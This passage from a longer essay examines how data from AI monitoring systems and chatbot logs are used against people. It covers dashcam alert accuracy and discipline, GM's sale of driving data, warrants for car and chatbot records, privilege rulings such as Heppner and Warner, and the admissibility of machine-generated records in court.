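Vendors publish accuracy figures for their cameras, but they have reasons to choose flattering tests. Motive promoted a test-track study in which its dashcam alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86% of the time, compared with 21% for its competitor Samsara's. FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* reports that an arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million and a permanent injunction in a dispute over Motive's marketing, including its use of this study. The arbitration involved no admission of liability, and the decision is sealed.

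Even if both percentages were right, they would be of little help to a driver accused on the basis of an alert, because they measure how often the cameras caught unsafe driving, not how often the cameras flagged safe driving by mistake.

Phone use while driving is far more common than planned violence, so a dashcam's phone alert is more likely to be true than an equally accurate chatbot's alarm about violence. Suppose a camera makes 10,000 checks across a fleet, and a driver is holding a phone in 200 of them. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce 180 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about 65% of its alerts will be right. But every alert about a driver who never touches a phone is false, and if that driver often reaches for a dark wallet or an insulin pen, the repeated alerts may look like evidence of a phone habit.

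The video can settle many of these disputes, and it can clear drivers of other accusations besides phone use, such as causing a crash. In October 2024, a driver's dashcam on the Belt Parkway in Queens, New York, showed the car in front stop and then reverse into hers. Without the video, an insurer would probably have taken it for an ordinary rear-end collision and blamed her.

She owned the camera and could publish what it recorded, but a fleet driver usually depends on the employer to save and release footage. Haling warns injured people's lawyers that companies may hand over the road-facing footage and leave out the driver-facing footage. A driver who was looking straight ahead when someone else caused a crash needs the driver-facing footage just as much.

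Vendors advertise that their cameras exonerate drivers, and in some cases the cameras surely do. But customers' success stories leave out the clips that showed the driver at fault and those that were unclear. To produce a useful figure, someone other than the vendor would have to count all three outcomes across every crash that a fleet's cameras recorded.

### When the alerts incriminate the fleet

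After a serious crash, an injured person's lawyer will look for the same alerts, mainly to show what the employer knew. *Discovery goals with truck driver behavior-monitoring systems* (Chaloupka, 2026) advises lawyers to obtain every clip from the months before the crash, the notes from each coaching session and the driver's monthly summaries.

The records can also greatly increase what the employer has to pay. In California, an employer that accepts responsibility for its driver's negligence can often keep evidence of its own poor supervision away from the jury. Haling explains that a viable claim for punitive damages lets the jury hear that evidence. Such a claim requires malice or conscious disregard by an officer, director or manager with real power over company policy, so showing that one supervisor ignored alerts may not be enough. Haling suggests looking for a company-wide policy of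 clearing severe alerts without acting on them.

According to Chaloupka, customers can change what counts as an event. A fleet might record a distraction after three seconds of looking at a phone, or only after five. It might log speeding after ten seconds at five miles an hour over the limit, or only after five minutes at 20 over the limit. Chaloupka uses these choices to show what a company cared about. They also mean that two people who drive identically can have very different scorecards at two companies, and that a driver's record can get worse just because a manager changes a setting.

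Trucknews' *Ignoring telematics data could expose fleets to nuclear verdicts* describes a case recounted by Doug Marcello, a lawyer for the trucking industry. A lorry from a flooring company's fleet of four drifted off the road at about two in the morning and hit a driver who had stopped on the shoulder. The injured man had received no treatment, but the jury awarded $26 million. Marcello attributes this to the company having installed speed monitors and then ignored them. He was speaking at a conference held by Motive, which sells such monitoring, and other facts may have influenced the jury. Still, it is plausible that a fleet looks worse if it ignores a warning system it bought than if it never had one.

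Chaloupka thinks a two-minute coaching session won't change a driver who believes he may scroll on his phone whenever he likes, and that a company must be willing to dismiss him. An employer worried about a $26 million verdict may go further and treat every alert as true, which is a problem for drivers.

The lawyers complain about alerts that nobody acted on, and checking an alert is a way of acting on it. A note that reads "object was a wallet, clip saved, alert removed from scorecard" protects the driver and also shows a later jury that someone looked. Chaloupka describes a haulage company where review worked poorly. The dispatchers who reviewed the clips had never driven a heavy lorry, and they couldn't see whether a driver was on his first distraction event or his tenth. Drivers argued with them about what the video showed, and the events continued.

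### Selling driving data to insurers

Many owners of General Motors (GM) cars say they did not know their driving was being scored, unlike employees who know there is a camera on the windscreen. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised the owners' allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage, in *In re: Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026). GM installed its OnStar telematics in all its vehicles from the 2015 model year. In 2016 it launched Smart Driver, which gave owners game-style feedback on their driving. The programme logged hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles an hour, unfastened seatbelts and late-night driving.

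GM sold driving data to two analytics companies, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which calculated a driving score for each customer and charged insurers for access to their databases. According to the plaintiffs, insurers with 42% of the American car insurance market were using the LexisNexis database by 2022.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued GM on 26 February 2026. *State of Iowa v. General Motors LLC* (2026) lists 36 kinds of data that GM allegedly sold, from GPS coordinates to whether the driver's seatbelt was latched. It cites more than 16 million customers nationwide and more than 186,000 affected vehicles in Iowa. Dealers earned commission for enrolling buyers, and buyers saw enrolment screens with instructions to complete the steps before taking ownership of the car. Anyone who declined saw warnings about losing safety features. Customers could join in several ways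 but cancel only by telephone. The state says insurers used the data to raise premiums and to drop or refuse customers.

In 2024, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt, had asked LexisNexis for his file after his insurance premium had gone up by 21%. The 258-page file covered 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in the previous six months. It listed times, distances, and instances of speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration, but not where they had gone.

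A file like this has the same weaknesses as a fleet scorecard. It may not show who was driving. A driver may have braked hard because they were following too closely or because they stopped for a child, and a nurse who drives late at night to work shifts is doing nothing wrong. An insurer can reply that it is estimating risk, not accusing anyone. If drivers who brake hard have more crashes on average, a higher premium may be accurate for the group even when it is unfair to the careful driver who stopped for the child.

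Prince (2026) argues in *Tel-AI-Matic Privacy* that telematics-based pricing could make roads safer and limit discrimination in insurance. But the same data can reveal a person's health or other protected traits, and she worries that adding AI to the models could threaten those benefits. Her case for telematics is strongest when drivers know they are being scored, because they won't slow down to improve a score they don't know about.

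In April 2026 the federal court in Georgia allowed most of the owners' claims to continue, including wiretapping claims against GM. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026) reports that LexisNexis and Verisk must also answer claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law lets people see and dispute what certain companies report about them, so it could let drivers dispute a recorded hard brake. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. GM has ended Smart Driver and stopped sending data to LexisNexis and Verisk, but those companies still hold the data they received, and the owners say GM continues to share data with others.

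Regulators have moved faster. Orrick's *Iowa attorney general files lawsuit against automaker* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order in January 2026 barring GM from disclosing certain location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. In May GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million. According to the law firm Finnegan, GM must also delete its retained driving data within 180 days, unless customers agree to limited internal uses, and tell LexisNexis and Verisk to delete theirs. Deletion won't repay anyone already charged more for insurance. Iowa is seeking restitution as well as penalties of up to $40,000 per violation.

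Texas sued GM in August 2024, and Arkansas, Nebraska and Indiana have brought similar cases. In October 2025, a bankruptcy judge ruled that Texas could not hold today's GM liable for alleged misconduct before the company's 2009 bankruptcy sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Escapes Pre-Bankruptcy Claims in Texas Data-Selling Lawsuit* (2025). The ruling concerned which company is liable for the old conduct and did not approve the later sale of driving data.

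### Drivers' faces and other people's number plates

Illinois has an unusually strict biometric data law that requires companies to get informed written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. David Karling, a lorry driver, sued the dashcam provider Samsara under this law, and in July 2022 a federal judge let his proposed class action proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dashcam Provider Must Face Trucker’s Proposed BIPA Class Action* (2022). Drivers have brought similar claims against Lytx, whose DriveCam was one of the first widely used fleet cameras.

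These cases raise the question of whether the law covers the software's first step in judging a driver, which is marking points on the face. A vendor can argue that these points locate the driver's eyes but don't identify the driver. The drivers can respond that the law protects the scan itself, regardless of how the company uses it. If the drivers are right, a camera could break the law even if it never raised a false alarm, and written consent would fix the legal problem without making the alerts more accurate.

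Two drivers, Adam Dean and Christian Erickson, sued Motive on 24 July 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1617* (2026) summarises their allegations that Motive's dashcams collected drivers' biometric data without proper consent and read the number plates of passing vehicles, storing each with a time and place. If the allegation about number plates is true, the dashcams also record motorists who have never dealt with the haulier or Motive. Repeated sightings by a large fleet could reveal a motorist's routine, such as weekly visits to a clinic.

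### When police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts disagree about how it applies to the recorder in a crashed car. In *People v. Diaz* (2013), a California appeals court held that a driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in her speed and braking on a public road, since anyone there could have observed them. A Florida appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Worsham* (2017), comparing the recorder to a mobile phone and excluding data that police had downloaded from an impounded car without a warrant.

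Georgia's Supreme Court ruled on narrower grounds in *Mobley v. State* (2019), which is unrelated to the Workday case. After a collision that killed two people, officers connected a device to Victor Mobley's car at the scene and found that he had been travelling at nearly 100 miles an hour. The court held that entering the car to retrieve the data was a search, whether or not his speed was private. An investigator obtained a warrant the next day, but the court held that this did not cure the earlier search. Under this reasoning, police usually need to do only a little more paperwork, because a fatal crash will often give them grounds for a warrant.

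The Georgia reasoning is less helpful when the data are on a company's server and no officer has to enter the car. The US Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required a warrant for a week or more of mobile phone location records, even though a phone company held them. The same rule should arguably apply to a car's location history, which is similar. In practice, much depends on whether the carmaker insists on a warrant. In 2024, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported that eight carmakers would give police location data in response to a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval.

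An employer can also simply offer its footage to the police, since the Fourth Amendment limits the state and not a private company acting on its own. A fleet driver has little protection in that case. Even where a warrant is required, it concerns how police get the data, and a lawfully obtained alert can still be wrong. (The Swiss prosecutor in the Müller case had his dashboard images and still had to infer that he was tired.)

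### Robotaxis and delivery robots

Robotaxis have no driver, but their cameras film everyone nearby. In 2023 Bloomberg found nine search warrants for footage that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had served on the robotaxi company Waymo. Detectives investigating the murder of an Uber driver sought one of them after seeing in other video that several Waymo cars had passed at about the right time.

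Police use a warrant of this kind to find out what happened at a place. The footage may identify a killer, but it may also show a dozen people walking home, one of whom resembles the suspect or owns a similar car. It is safer than a label such as "suspicious" because it contains no judgement about these people. But police then make that judgement themselves, and a passer-by may not know that video exists that could show them walking away before the shooting.

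A case involving delivery robots is simpler because the operator was also the victim. The news site 404 Media reported in 2023 that Serve Robotics, which runs food delivery robots in Los Angeles, had given police video of two men trying to steal one. Both were convicted. Serve had as much right to offer its video as a shopkeeper with a security camera. But its robots travel along public pavements all day, and once an operator has helped police with a theft, they will sooner or later ask it for video of a fight or a protest that a robot merely passed. An operator would do well to decide beforehand whether to insist on a warrant.

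### From an alert to discipline

Before installing cameras, an employer has to decide whether to use them to discipline drivers. If drivers can lose their jobs over a phone alert, they should know that, what triggers an alert, and who can watch the video. Garcia says that Figueroa told its drivers almost the opposite. An employer that has promised to use its cameras only for accidents should keep that promise or openly withdraw it before disciplining anyone.

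After a serious alert, the first step is to save the clip, the minutes around it and the view from the other camera before new footage replaces them. Ideally, the reviewer should watch without seeing the alert's label, because someone who has just read "using a phone" is likely to see a phone. They need to check who was driving, whether the vehicle was moving and what was in the driver's hand. The reviewer should understand the work and should not be a manager the driver has complained about.

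The driver should then see the same video and get to explain it before anyone decides on a penalty. A signature on the warning should mean only that the driver has received it. Otherwise, a driver who disputes the alert has to choose between confessing by signing and looking defiant by refusing, as Garcia may have had to.

An employer can still take a driver who may be dangerous off driving duties, with pay, for the day or two that a review needs. US federal rules forbid commercial drivers from using a hand-held phone while driving, and using one in a lorry full of fuel could have terrible consequences. If the video confirms the alert, dismissal may be fair, provided other drivers who did the same thing faced the same penalty.

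If the video is missing or unclear, the alert alone justifies a conversation and perhaps closer attention for a while, but not a dismissal. The employer should remove false alerts from the driver's scorecard and keep a count of them. A camera that repeatedly flags wallets as phones needs a different setting, and drivers it flags later will want to know about those errors.

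## Obtaining chatbot logs, and the limits that privacy and privilege set

When nobody has reported a chat, police and opposing lawyers in civil lawsuits can look for it on the user's phone or computer, or demand it from the operator. The legal test they have to meet varies a great deal, even for the same chat.

Part of that test comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US statute that limits when companies handling people's messages may disclose them. Congress wrote it long before today's chatbots, and it is still unclear whether the Act covers them.

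### Searching a phone, or serving a warrant on the operator

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one taken from someone under arrest. They must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and describe what they are looking for. They need no warrant if the owner consents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which, according to police, the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search, and they found ChatGPT conversations. The Stored Communications Act doesn't restrict this kind of search, because no company discloses anything. The chatbot's operator may never learn that police have read the chats.

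Under the Act, police can get basic account details stored on a company's servers, such as a name, with just a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for content. OpenAI (2026) applies the same division to US government requests, and tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant.

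Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel of lawyers who thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but conceded that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. One part of the Act covers services that let users send or receive communications, but a message to ChatGPT has no human recipient. Another part covers companies that store or process data for the public, but protects the content only if the company may not access it for other purposes. OpenAI uses many consumer chats to train its models. Even if the Act applies, a defendant can't use it to keep out chats that police obtained in breach of it, and has to rely on the Constitution instead.

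In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. The man had argued that the search would expose his defence strategy. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), the judge left that question open but allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later. By then, someone outside his defence team may have had to read the records to sort them.

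### How often governments ask

The number of government requests is small but growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, the latest period for which it has reported how often it complied, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts.

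| Company and period | Content | Account details and other non-content data | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

The figures in brackets count the requests that led to a disclosure. OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. The company may have been strict, or the police may have failed to explain why they couldn't wait for a warrant.

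These reports leave out civil demands and chats that police find on phones. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. That is surely an undercount, since much of what investigators and litigants collect never becomes public.

### Whether the Constitution requires a warrant

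The Fourth Amendment protects information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in his cheques, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass on what he revealed to it. Three years later it applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the telephone numbers a person dials. Read broadly, the doctrine would leave every chat on an operator's servers unprotected.

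The U.S. Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter*, its 2018 decision on phone location records, and limited it further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant requiring Google to produce data on phones that had been within 150 metres of it. Google eventually identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court ruled that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only about two hours of his movements. Google's customers do not share their location in the ordinary sense of wanting the company to see or use it. The Court compared the location history to a personal journal, and to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

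The Chatrie opinion doesn't mention AI. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read it as a two-part test: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the person shared them for the company's own use. Chats easily satisfy the first part, since people type out fears and plans that location records can't show. The second part is a harder question, because ChatGPT users want ChatGPT to read their messages and answer them, while phone owners don't need Google to look at their location history.

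A user can reply that wanting a program to process a message is different from wanting the company's staff to read it. Email providers' software also scans messages, for example to catch spam, yet in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider, and that the government needs a warrant for them. Suarez and Mieczkowski would therefore rely on *Warshak* for the content of chats and on *Chatrie* to answer the third-party doctrine. This seems the better view, but not every court will share it. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court, ruling before *Chatrie*, found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

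In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no federal decision on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories. Courts may not get many chances to decide, because OpenAI already asks for a warrant before handing them over. Even a defendant who persuades a court that the Fourth Amendment applies may still fail to keep the chats out of evidence. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* explains that the Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the search in that case was reasonable and whether prosecutors could use the data even if it wasn't. The trial court had already allowed prosecutors to use the data because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

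### When police know the prompt but not the person

Most warrants start with a suspect, but a reverse warrant requires a company to identify everyone who matches a clue. The first known federal example involving a chatbot dates from September 2025. Child exploitation investigators knew a suspect only by his online username, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the reply. Prosecutors obtained a warrant that described the user by this exchange and required OpenAI to identify him.

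Such a specific exchange probably pointed to one account. The same technique would be much more dangerous if police investigating a poisoning sought to identify everyone who had asked ChatGPT which poisons are hard to detect. The results would certainly include crime writers, whether or not they included the killer. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a warrant covering all phones in an area was an unconstitutional general warrant, the kind that lets officers search broadly until they find something. *Chatrie* did not settle what an area-wide warrant must contain to be valid.

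OpenAI's rules require a government request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" an account. A unique prompt may meet that standard, but a common question about poisons does not. In a 2023 case about Google searches, Colorado's Supreme Court held that judges must examine warrants that seek people by their search terms with particular care, because searching involves free expression. That concern seems stronger for chatbot logs, since people express much more in a conversation with a chatbot than in a search.

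### Europe's different starting point

European Union law has no third-party doctrine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data no matter who holds it, so a company needs a legal basis both to store a user's chats and to disclose them. The company may keep the chats only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. An American warrant does not automatically provide a basis for sending European data to the United States, though an international agreement might.

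The GDPR also gives people a right to obtain their own data, including judgements about them as well as their words. If OpenAI's software had labelled someone's chat "planning violence", that person could in principle ask for the label, subject to exceptions such as those protecting criminal investigations. American users generally have no equivalent federal right.

Police in one EU country often have to request chatbot logs from a company in another. Under OpenAI's rules, its Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Irish authorities must present an Irish judicial order. Police from other countries normally have to go through their governments, although the company may sometimes respond to them directly.

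Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has offered a faster route. A court in one participating EU country can send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another, and the provider must normally respond within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. To obtain content, the suspected crime must usually either carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list of offences such as terrorism and child abuse. In many cross-border cases, the authorities in the provider's country also receive the order and can object to it, for example because a legal privilege protects the data.

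It is uncertain whether this regulation also covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, and to services for which storing data is a defining component. A chatbot that keeps years of searchable conversations might fit the second category. If it does, European police will get chats faster, but only for crimes that meet a written standard of seriousness, which American warrants do not require.

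### Demands in a civil lawsuit

In an American civil case, discovery lets each side demand documents from the other that are relevant to a claim or defence, if the demand is proportionate. It requires no probable cause and often no judge. Opponents can ask for a person's chats just as they ask for emails, and the Stored Communications Act does not stop users from handing them over. Deleting chats once a lawsuit looks likely can lead to penalties.

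A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In October 2024, he had told ChatGPT that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement, and that his father had asked what would make him happy if that didn't. R.K.C. wanted to know what his father meant.

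By late July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. According to TechSpot, his lawyers said they were worried about putting him through a long trial. The companies denied his claims, and one of his lawyers, Mike Morgan, said the chats had not affected the outcome. Morgan added that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a parent or therapist, without realising they could end up in a defence expert's report.

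The companies had a plausible reason to ask for R.K.C.'s chats. Someone who sues over damage to their mental health makes their state of mind part of the case, and American courts often let defendants see even therapy records in that situation. A privilege for chatbot conversations with the same exception might not have helped him, but a narrower demand could have. His chats about social media and his moods were clearly relevant, while thousands of others, about homework or friends, may not have been.

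An opponent who can't get chats from the user may try the operator. If the Stored Communications Act covers the operator, the operator generally can't disclose the content of chats in response to a civil subpoena without the user's consent. OpenAI (2026) requires civil demands for American users' data to come through a California court, and says it will tell users before disclosure where legally possible and appropriate. It may also object if the requester hasn't first sought the data from the user through discovery. That gives the user a chance to argue about relevance and privilege, which the operator knows less about.

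### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI "to preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in Malkin, 2026, *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*). The order applied even to chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary.

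*The Surveillance State*, an opinion piece by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, calls the order an unconstitutional seizure of hundreds of millions of people's conversations. Courts routinely tell litigants to keep their own records, and the publishers wanted evidence against OpenAI, not against its users. But the scale of this order was extraordinary, and the users were not parties to the case. Police with a warrant might also have been able to get chats that OpenAI would have deleted without the order.

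That autumn, a narrower, negotiated arrangement replaced the broad order, according to ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI no longer had to save all new chats, but the publishers could still seek those it had already saved. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Even without a name, a chat can still include what the person typed about a divorce, an employer or an unusual illness.

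### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge chats

In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the court file already contained chats from Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI had closed without telling the police. OpenAI wanted to keep the chats from the public. American courts presume that the public may read court filings, so the company had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy.

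On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not justified sealing the conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited the continuing Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She also considered a blanket sealing request inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

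She set the release for 8 December, but held back chats with tactical advice or instructions for making weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, so a better-argued case could turn out differently. If other courts do rule that it does not apply, users will lose the Act's protection against civil subpoenas to operators. Police would still have to contend with the Fourth Amendment and with OpenAI's own warrant rule, which the company could change.

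The user in this case was dead, and the company trying to keep her chats secret might itself have been embarrassed by their release. A living user should get notice and a chance to object separately from the company.

### Two rulings on privilege, on the same day

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges ruled differently on whether a litigant's AI chats were protected. Bradley Heppner, a business executive, had learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said that he had given Claude information he got from them, planned to use the results when talking to them, and later shared the documents with them. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

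In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents and published his reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and the judge considered that enough to decide the matter. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question, but decided that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it cannot give any. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged.

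Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, so it did not cover documents that Heppner had written on his own initiative and that did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, much as an accountant hired to help a lawyer can.

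In the Michigan case, Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation, and represented herself after falling out with her lawyer. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* quotes Gilbarco's demand for "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. She answered that she had used ChatGPT as a drafting tool.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand. According to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*, it came after the deadline. He also held that it sought Warner's own thinking about her case, which was work product, and that she had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes him as explaining that AI programs are "tools, not persons" and warning that the opposite rule would defeat work product protection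 in almost every modern drafting environment.

Much of the difference comes from the law and the facts. Warner was acting as her own lawyer and didn't need attorney-client privilege. Disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy that privilege, whereas work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. The federal rules for civil cases also expressly protect material a party prepares without a lawyer. But the judges do seem to disagree about whether typing into a chatbot is telling a third party, as Rakoff treated it, or using software, as Patti did.

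Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy is open to doubt. Clients and lawyers email each other through companies that also reserve the right to answer government demands, and the emails stay privileged. *Chatrie* has since rejected similar reasoning under the Fourth Amendment, though judges applying privilege law don't have to follow it. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, object that a defendant who used an AI translator might lose the privilege, whereas one who used a human interpreter would normally keep it. The best reply is that Claude was acting as an interlocutor, the word used in the title of the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. A translator carries a client's words to the lawyer, but Heppner was asking Claude for its own analysis. His claim fails even without the privacy policy, because he wasn't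 communicating with a lawyer.

Later rulings have protected other people who represent themselves. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado called such a litigant "simultaneously the party and the advocate" in *Morgan v. V2X*, as Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* reports. The court still restricted the litigant's use of AI to keep the other side's confidential material out of consumer models, according to Law360's *Court* (2026). In June, the New York judge in *Assini v. Hayward* compared *Heppner* with *Warner* and refused to let one party obtain a self-represented opponent's prompts through a subpoena to OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

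Someone who can't afford a lawyer may therefore have more protection for their chats than a client who uses a chatbot to prepare for a meeting with their lawyer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions that *Heppner* left open, including what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, or when the tool is not public or has a stricter privacy policy.

### An "AI privilege" and narrower alternatives

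OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Many people do ask chatbots for legal or medical advice, and those who can't afford a professional may have nobody else to ask.

The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*, opposes the idea. In Robbins's view, recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practise, but no professional body can impose that penalty on a chatbot. An operator that screens chats for violence and refers some users to the police is also not keeping confidences as a lawyer would.

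A broad privilege could also protect the operators. The Tumbler Ridge families need the chats to show what ChatGPT told the shooter. If the law treated those chats as privileged, OpenAI could argue that it had to withhold them to protect its user. Giving the privilege to the user alone would not solve this, because a dead user can't waive it and a living one might refuse. The privilege would need an exception for lawsuits about the operator's own conduct, including those brought by people who never used the product.

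It would also be hard to decide which chatbot conversations a privilege should cover. Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice, not everything a client says to a lawyer, but people ask the same chatbot about divorce law, a rash and a recipe in one evening. Even a narrower privilege would probably have an exception for planned crimes, as attorney-client privilege does.

Several smaller changes would provide much of the useful protection. Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act to cover chatbots, so that police would need a warrant for content and civil litigants would have to ask the user first. Courts could extend the protection in *Warner* to people who have lawyers and are preparing for their own case, since a client's notes for a meeting are much the same whether or not a chatbot helped write them. Lawyers can already follow Rakoff's hint and instruct clients in writing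 to use a particular tool, preferably one whose operator promises not to train on the chats or disclose them voluntarily.

In cases like R.K.C.'s, a judge could limit the demand to certain subjects and dates, and read the most sensitive chats before deciding whether the other side may see them. Malkin mentions proposals to require confidentiality warnings. ChatGPT could have shown R.K.C. a warning when he mentioned the settlement, before he typed anything more about it. A warning buried in the terms of service would have done little to help him.

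## Getting a machine record admitted in court, and challenging it

A party that has lawfully obtained an unprivileged record still has to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence. American federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dawn, and its log contains the entry "06:42, driver drowsy". A prosecutor in a court that follows the federal rules wants to use the entry to prove that the driver was unfit to drive.

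### One alert and five tests

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters even slightly more or less probable, so an alert that sounds only twice as often for tired drivers as for rested ones would qualify. The judge may still exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and the defence could argue that jurors will read "drowsy" as a diagnosis.

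The prosecutor must then authenticate the entry by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it came from this car on this drive. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can do this by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The same low standard applies here, so the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the result is accurate. Rule 902(13) makes this easier by letting an engineer sign a certificate about the system instead of coming to court. The certificate can help to show that the car recorded the entry at 06:42, but not that the driver was drowsy.

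The hearsay rule doesn't keep the car's alert out, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person says, writes or conveys by conduct.

Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, sets a separate test for reliability. The party calling an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. An engineer who explained how the camera recognises drowsiness would have to meet this standard. But the prosecutor might call only the police officer who downloaded the log, who doesn't know how the system works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), he explains that it isn't clear Rule 702 applies when AI output is offered through a witness like this, or with a certificate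 and no witness.

The last test is the Sixth Amendment, which gives an accused person the right to confront the witnesses against them. Prosecutors generally can't use an absent person's testimonial statement, meaning roughly one made to help prove a crime, unless the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine that person. This rule doesn't cover the alert, because courts don't treat a machine as a witness and because the car sounded the alarm to wake a driver rather than to help prove a crime.

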